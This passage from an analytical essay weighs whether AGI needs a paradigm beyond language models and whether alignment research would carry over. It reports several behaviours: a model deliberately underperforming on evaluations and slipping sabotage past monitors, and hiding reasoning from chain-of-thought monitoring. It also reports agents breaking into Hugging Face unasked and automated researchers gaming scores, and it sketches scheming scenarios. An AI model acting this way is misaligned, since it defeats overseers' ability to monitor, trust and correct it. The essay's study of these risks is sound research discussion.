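However, people also make mistakes when they carry out long procedures by hand, and AGI only has to match people. A model with access to a computer can write a short program that solves the puzzle without error. Marcus could reasonably call this combination of network and program a hybrid of the kind he wants. If so, part of that hybrid already exists, and developers built it without a new theory of intelligence, by letting the model use ordinary software.

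Marcus also says that scaling hasn't produced AGI, which is true but is little evidence that it never will. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that enough computation would produce transformative AI, and still put its arrival around 2050. The absence of AGI in 2026 is therefore about as likely if scaling will eventually succeed as if it never will.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite AAAI's survey as evidence that most experts agree with them. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents doubted the current approach. AAAI's report says they thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to reach AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This wording covers all current approaches, not just language models, and concerns only scaling. Someone who expects AGI to need one more improvement as large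 as the transformer could answer "very unlikely" and still believe that AGI will be prosaic in Christiano's sense.

The sample also calls for caution. AAAI surveyed its own community and received answers from 475 people, about 20 per cent of them students. Most gave academia as their main affiliation (67 per cent), while 19 per cent worked in corporate research, where developers build the largest models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* treats the result as 76 per cent of all 475, which is probably wrong because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 per cent those on embodied AI, and 36 per cent those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people, and 76 per cent of them would be about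 110 to 200 people instead of 361.

AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published its report in March 2025, so respondents had seen early reasoning models at most. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers in early 2025 thought scaling alone wouldn't be enough. We can infer little from it about what they think now, or whether they expected whatever else was needed to be a large change.

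### What counts as a new idea

In a 2026 talk, Sam Altman said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers" were over the older LSTM networks. He added that he would use AI to help look for it. In his article, Marcus presents this as a concession that AGI needs breakthroughs beyond scaling, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

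In the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicted that a better architecture exists and recommended that researchers search for it, which is compatible with expecting AGI to arrive without one. Marcus points out that Altman didn't claim to have found it. The comparison is with the transformer, and a gain of that kind would fall well inside Christiano's definition.

Whether the main advances since 2016 fit the prosaic AGI assumption depends heavily on how people define it. The table shows how each advance fares under three definitions: the narrowest, which allows only bigger versions of existing systems; Christiano's; and Google DeepMind's, which is much broader than Christiano's.

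| Change | Only bigger versions | Christiano's definition | Google DeepMind's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | Outside, as a new network design | Inside, since attention was already on his list of components | Inside |
| Training on human feedback (2017, in chatbots by 2022) | Outside, as a new training stage | Inside, since it combines RL with a network that predicts human choices | Inside |
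| RL for long reasoning (2024) | Outside, as a new use of RL and computation | Probably inside | Inside |
| Byrnes's brain-like algorithm (undiscovered) | Outside | Outside | Possibly inside |

On the narrowest reading, the assumption has already failed three times, although AI kept improving. Few people would consider that a useful test.

The hardest case under Christiano's definition is RL for long reasoning. OpenAI and others rewarded models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. This changed what the models could do and made extra computation useful at a new stage, so the method can reasonably be called a new idea. But it closely resembles Christiano's 2016 sketch of a fast-thinking network with memory and RL, since the written chain works as a kind of memory. A programmer in 2016 could have described such a system but probably couldn't have made it work.

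Christiano's expectation that RL would be the main way past the human level was partly right. For several years, language models got most of their ability from pretraining, which is a form of imitation, and developers used RL mainly to make the models' answers more helpful. Since 2024, RL has contributed more to the models' abilities, as he expected. But it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from human text, unlike the RL used in the game-playing systems he had in mind.

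The result of his test, whether someone could already write down code that might work, also depends on the year. Reasoning models pass it in 2026, and so do many proposals for continual learning. If one of these leads to AGI, that AGI will be prosaic by the standards of 2026, even if nobody could have written the code in 2016. Anyone betting on the prosaic AGI assumption therefore has to say which year's ideas count as known.

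### The record to late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports that the best AI score on the hidden test environments was 0.5 per cent when the benchmark was released in March and 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on them. That score came from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), and the foundation treats it as the one to compare with other models' scores.

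A very low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence that AI has reached a limit of its paradigm. The March score might have suggested that current methods couldn't handle unfamiliar situations, but that conclusion looked wrong six months later. The later result also counts against any claim that current systems can't learn anything new during a task.

It is less of a problem for Byrnes, whose argument concerns deep structures of new concepts. The environments are short and have a definite way to succeed, whereas his example of what AGI should be able to do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Nobody can infer from a benchmark score, either, whether a large gain came from scale, practice on similar games or a new idea.

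On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The difference of 37 percentage points suggests that handling a long context was one of the main obstacles. Sceptics could take this to mean that memory is a weakness of current models. Their opponents could reply that ordinary software was enough to fix it, at least on these games. The foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI.

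The evidence from mathematics is also mixed. In early 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't come up with new and useful conceptual frames. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others might contain errors. Proving theorems isn't the same as inventing a subject such as linear algebra, but work on this scale makes it harder to argue that the models only repeat what people already know.

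Use in the economy might be a better test, because employers pay for complete jobs rather than answers to isolated questions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he thought the models lacked the abilities needed for broad economic value, and he rejected the common explanation that companies are slow to adopt any new technology. He cited Byrnes, who asks why skilled and experienced immigrants can fit into the economy so quickly. Patel still expected AGI within a decade or two, so someone can believe both that important abilities are missing and that researchers will supply them fairly soon.

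### Whether a new paradigm would mean delay

Many people infer that AGI is far away from the claim that language models can't become AGI. Scott Alexander disputes this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He lists the main discoveries behind today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and asks how far back a different path to AGI would have to branch off. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun might accept both, which would place the wrong turn around 2017, with the transformer and the language model. The question is then how long another advance of that size is likely to take.

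Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The mathematics is simple. Assume that today is a random moment in the wait between two advances, so that the fraction of the wait already over is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. If *t* years have passed, then

P(at least *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so nine years after the transformer, the median wait for an equal advance is nine more years. The advance has a 25 per cent chance of having arrived when the formula equals 0.75, which happens at *s* = *t*/3, or three years. Someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer should therefore put a 25 per cent chance on that advance arriving by about 2029. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to be enough predict AGI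 at about the same time.

The result depends heavily on which past advance the new one has to match. The table applies the formula to several items on his list.

| Advance to match | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
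| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

LeCun's position fits the second or third row. Byrnes wants a different learning algorithm, and Marcus wants deep learning plus something else, so their missing ideas might belong in the last row, where the waits are much longer. Nobody can measure the size of an idea that doesn't exist yet. Even in the transformer's row, the wait has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding 27 years. So although the formula is a good argument against confidence that AGI is far away, it doesn't support confidence that it is near.

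An advance as large as the transformer might also not be the one AGI needs. If the next such advance had an even chance of being the right one, the 25 per cent chance within three years would fall to about 12.5 per cent. If AGI needed two advances in sequence, the wait would be longer still.

The formula also uses only the time since the last advance. Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries will take longer because the easy ones come first. He answers that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and that AI itself will soon contribute, so he treats the waits the formula predicts as an upper bound. But he also says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If most of the new researchers are working on language models, their number is a poor measure of the effort going into alternatives. François Chollet,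 who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has argued that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years because excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else.

After the discovery, developers would still have to turn it into a working system. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and wouldn't have to do so again, because the data centres already exist. This is plausible for an algorithm that runs well on the same chips and learns from the same data, but a very different one might need other hardware or years of engineering. A five-year delay would move the 25 per cent point from 2029 to 2034.

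People disagree about how long this stage could take. In a 2025 debate, one writer argued that no new paradigm could go from conception to AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that in 2018 it would have sounded absurd to predict that an obscure approach would soon solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems and attract hundreds of billions of dollars, yet language models did both in seven years. The writer answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example did little to show that seven years was enough. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a new paradigm can change AI very quickly and still fall short of AGI.

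Cheaper computation is a separate reason to expect alternative paradigms. A commenter on Byrnes's work estimated that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many small groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. The commenter thought this reason alone shouldn't raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent. Another reader saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years if language models failed, because neuroscientists had studied the brain for so long without finding its algorithm.

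In his last argument, which doesn't use Lindy's law, Alexander expects that if progress in language models stops, companies will spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then progress will continue from the same level at about the same rate. Present trends would then be a good guide even if language models never reach AGI. The argument assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough, which nobody can know in advance, and that the new paradigm would improve at the old pace. If Byrnes is right about how little computation a brain-like algorithm needs, progress after the switch would be much faster than the trend, and people would have less time to react than they do with language models.

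## Whether alignment research on current models would carry over to a new paradigm

If a new kind of AI overtook language models within a few years, researchers would have to align it mostly with what they already knew. Some of that knowledge depends on features of language models, such as reasoning in written words. Some applies to any system that learned its behaviour, and some to any capable machine. Carry-over, the share of an alignment result's value that survives a change of paradigm, therefore varies between kinds of research.

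Whether alignment research carries over also depends on the size of the change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates evolutions of the current paradigm from shifts to a new one. It treats continual learning and longer memory as evolutions, because large research communities already work on them with frontier models. A completely new architecture or optimisation procedure would be a shift. Google DeepMind expects to rethink its plan after a shift, but an evolution can also make a particular method useless.

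### What different kinds of research depend on

The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured carry-over for most kinds of alignment research.

| Research | Depends mainly on | Carry-over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Language models | Low | The AI has to do much of its thinking in text that people can read |
| Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests | Language models | Low | The training builds on what the model already learned from human text |
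| Mechanistic interpretability | Learned systems | Medium | Every neural network has internal activity to analyse, but many tools fit one design |
| Learning a reward from human comparisons | Learned systems | Medium to high | It suits any system that a reward can train and whose behaviour people can judge |
| Containment, such as limiting an AI's access and recording its actions | Neither | High | An untrustworthy program needs limits whatever its design |

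Even containment could lose some of its value. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once people know how to build brain-like AGI, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. Containment techniques would still work, but the few companies that now use them would run only a small share of the dangerous systems.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether interpretability techniques designed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at every earlier word in its context, while a recurrent network keeps a compressed summary and updates it as it reads. The researchers steered the models by changing their internal activity, read off predictions before the final layer, and tried to recover correct answers from models they had trained to give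 false ones. Most of the techniques worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the compressed summary.

This is good evidence that interpretability research can carry over to a new architecture. But Mamba and RWKV are still language models, and *Foom & Doom 2* predicts a much bigger shift than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reported that the vast majority of research in the field had covered three families of models, one for images and two for text, and that it was still somewhat unclear how far the findings applied to others.

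### A method that weakened within the paradigm

Monitoring written reasoning has already become less reliable within the current paradigm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

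These were mostly tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considered Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. Still, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

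Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. By most definitions, looped transformers are still within the current paradigm.

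### The case for little carry-over

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that people use the word "AI" for two different things. The first is the subject of the classic worry, systems that model the world and plan as people do, but with greater ability and different values. Humans are the only known example of such planners, and people with slightly different values often become bitter enemies. The second is whatever current training produces, which is what empirical research studies.

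The essay's writer accepts the evidence that language models of the time weren't secretly plotting, but takes it as a sign that they aren't on the way to AGI. In this view, the same limits keep the models safe and stop them from founding new sciences, so removing those limits to make AI more capable also removes the safety. Studying language models might then teach people as little about aligning AGI as gorilla neurology teaches about winning a debate in moral philosophy.

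The essay also describes a scenario in which a researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe and stops thinking about safety. Later, the researcher finds a small change to the architecture that removes some limitation, without noticing that the argument for safety depended on that limitation. The new system schemes, and nobody is looking for scheming because everyone believes that AI doesn't do that. In this case, research on current models is worse than useless, because it gives people false confidence.

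Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the conclusion was "pretty overstated". He would have agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about much more powerful systems. But he thought researchers could still learn a lot from current models through careful experiments, such as building a model with a dangerous trait and testing whether their methods detect or remove it. The writer conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it. The writer's main claim was that current models may lack important parts of an AGI's thinking, so nobody should assume an AGI will share their limitations.

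This is a good argument against treating well-behaved chatbots as proof that AGI will be safe. It is a much weaker argument against carrying over alignment methods, because sandboxing and debate don't depend on assuming that the AI can't plot. The essay also predicted that language models would pose no danger of their own accord even at a thousand times the scale. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. That is far from a plan to take over the world, but it makes current models look less distinct from dangerous planners, and so makes research on them more relevant.

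Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the hard parts of alignment for about a decade, is pessimistic for a different reason, which doesn't assume that AGI will differ from current AI. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he argues that minds are so large, complex and interdependent that researchers have to study them directly. He thinks anyone who sticks to tidy experiments or mathematics is studying what is easy to study instead of what they need to understand. If someone studies a chess program and finds it too simple to teach them much about minds, he thinks they should consider the wider conclusion that nothing unlike a mind will teach them much about minds.

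In the comments, he compares alignment with trying to reach the Moon from ancient Greece. He likens most current alignment research to drawing better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to useful lenses, and most agent foundations research is like mathematicians playing around, which leads to calculus after a very long time. He can't name what would actually solve the problem within 50 years. He values some current research for helping other people see the risks. He thinks raising this awareness may matter more than alignment research because it could slow AGI development.

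Benson-Tilsen describes his own advice as confident and given without evidence or justification. His analogy also assumes what it is meant to illustrate. Sketching the Moon doesn't help anyone build a rocket, but building a small rocket does, and critics disagree about which of these a language model resembles. If he is right, though, current research would be worth little even if AGI turned out to be a language model, so his objection is to the value of the research itself, whether or not it would carry over to a new paradigm.

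### The case for more

Most proposed alternatives to language models, including those of LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes, still learn. Developers of any of these would need to know whether the system had learned what they intended, and whether it would still behave well in new situations. But Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be much more prone to scheming than language models, so a method for finding mislearned goals might still apply, but there might be far more of them to find.

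Research skills can carry over even when particular tools don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, traces the field from image-recognition networks to recurrent networks and then to transformers. Ideas carried over as the field moved between architectures. For example, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, grew out of decades of earlier work on representing data with a few active elements. The survey still lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

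The same history shows that adaptation can be slow. Researchers were inspecting what image networks had learned by 2014, but they could not extract features from models with billions of parameters until mid-2024. If a new paradigm went from unimpressive to superintelligent in about two years, as Byrnes expects, skilled researchers would start with an advantage but might not have time to use it.

Researchers can also test many deep learning methods on small models and track how the results change as the models grow. If a new paradigm worked the same way, they could try existing alignment methods on its first, weak systems and fix whatever broke. This would help much less if weak and strong systems needed fundamentally different methods. Cheap training, which Byrnes also expects, would let more people run such experiments, but also let more people build dangerous systems.

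### Starting on an AGI that isn't a language model

Researchers don't need alignment work on current models to carry over if they can study the new paradigm before it arrives. Byrnes made this case in a reply to Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who co-founded Numenta and Vicarious and moved to DeepMind in 2022. Both expect AGI to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex. George compares language models to airships, which were impressive until aeroplanes overtook them. He wants to discover the algorithm and hopes people will deal with problems as they appear. Byrnes wants researchers to work out, before anyone discovers the algorithm, how to give such an AGI good motives.

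Byrnes thinks researchers know enough to begin. The brain seems to learn a model of the world and use it to plan, guided by something like reward. Nobody knows the details, but programs of this general type already exist, and they don't develop good motives on their own. If developers gave MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, a reward of zero whatever it did, it would make random moves forever and never try to improve the lives of the ghosts in Pac-Man. Byrnes asks anyone who thinks good motives will appear naturally to write out a rough program and explain how it would produce them.

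Byrnes says that people's innate drives, such as hunger and the desire for friendship, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that help control aggression, and others that help control care for the young. Byrnes therefore thinks studying these two regions could show how to design an AGI's drives, while decoding the cortex would make AGI more capable and contribute almost nothing to alignment.

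Christiano recommended studying prosaic AGI partly because researchers could already describe it well enough to start. Byrnes's example of brain-like AGI weakens that reason. It isn't prosaic, but researchers can describe how reward is supposed to shape its motives, which may be the part that alignment research most needs to understand. Still, Christiano wanted researchers to get their methods working on real systems, and nobody can yet do that with brain-like AGI. Early work has to rely on simplified programs and neuroscience, and mistakes will be harder to notice.

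The two problems also have a lot in common, since both men worry that nobody knows how to choose rewards that would give a powerful system good motives. So research on the prosaic AGI Christiano originally had in mind might help more with brain-like AGI than recent research that depends on what language models learn from human text.

### Using current models as a bridge

Even if none of the methods for aligning language models work on the next paradigm, aligned language models could do the research needed to find new ones. This argument was implicit in OpenAI's 2022 plan to build AI that does alignment research. Greenblatt thinks that well-aligned AI no smarter than people, but cheap and a hundred times as fast, could do far more alignment research in a year than people have done so far.

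Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) suggests starting with AI that does empirical research. This AI could test and improve methods for overseeing AI, examining its internals and detecting scheming, and people could use those methods to check its later, more ambitious work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan would continue through bootstrapping, which Google DeepMind also relies on. Each generation of agents helps people gather evidence that the next isn't scheming. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, the existing agents can handle the research it requires.

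Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that using AI agents to do alignment research could fail even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes many judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about an AI's behaviour in the real world. If people train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

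The agents may also repeat one another's mistakes because they share weights and training data. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new system is scheming. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024 if they are independent, but they may not reduce the odds at all if they all rest on the same false assumption. A new paradigm could easily invalidate an assumption that a whole body of research shares. It could also bring a large jump in capability when the plan depends on a small one.

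Byrnes considers a related claim, that language models will discover the new paradigm themselves. He doubts it, and expects them to be helpful tools like the software and websites researchers already use. He also says he isn't sure he cares if they do discover it, because the greater danger begins afterwards. Neither reply settles whether language models could help align the new system in the short time he expects people to have.

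### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Anthropic has begun to test whether language models can do alignment research and help align themselves (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, April 2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

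In a broader study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way to train a small language model, wrote a short paper describing the method, and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

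For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a perfect score of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, which is higher when a method improves all of them. Closing 90 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of another gives 30 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 50. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and the agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

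Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. But each person had only one attempt, while each of the agents' winning results was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

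A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65 per cent of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, reached 72 per cent. This was the study's closest test of whether current models could help align those of a new paradigm, since a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, and both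 were language models from the same company.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that people already know how to measure, all within the current paradigm. They didn't test whether agents can find unknown problems or make the hard judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, or whether the gains last after extensive RL on other tasks. The agents also relied heavily on existing research about language models. On flattery, for example, 98 per cent of their methods developed one published idea, and removing the literature survey lowered the score by nearly nine percentage points, though in a single run. A new kind of AI would have no such literature or benchmarks at first, so the agents would lose the help they used most.

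### An illustration of what carry-over is worth

Let *p* be the probability that the paradigm doesn't change before AGI, and *c* the average carry-over if it does. If work on current models is worth 1 when the paradigm lasts, its expected value is

*V* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

With invented values of *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65.

Alignment work on one particular alternative, such as brain-like AGI, has a lower expected value if that alternative has a 10 per cent chance of producing the first AGI and the work keeps 10 per cent of its value if something else does. Its expected value is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. An hour spent on the alternative would have to achieve about 3.4 times as much as an hour spent on current models to have the same expected value. The table shows how that multiple changes with *p* and *c*.

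| Chance of no paradigm change | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Carry-over matters most to people who expect the paradigm to change. If the chance of no change (*p*) is 20 per cent, raising *c* from 0 to 0.6 more than triples the value of work on current models, while at 80 per cent it adds only 15 per cent. If the bridging argument is right, *c* is higher, because language models would produce some of the new methods. False confidence could make *c* negative. With *p* at 0.5 and *c* at −0.2, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

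An hour of work on a neglected alternative to language models could plausibly achieve 3.4 times as much as an hour on language models. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If they all work on that basis and everyone else works on alternatives, language models get at least 19 times as much effort. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total. On that assumption, an extra hour on the alternatives would achieve about 19 times as much if the problems were otherwise equally easy to work on. They probably aren't, because nobody can experiment on an AI that doesn't exist. The alternative would still be the better use of an hour unless this made the work less than about a fifth as productive.
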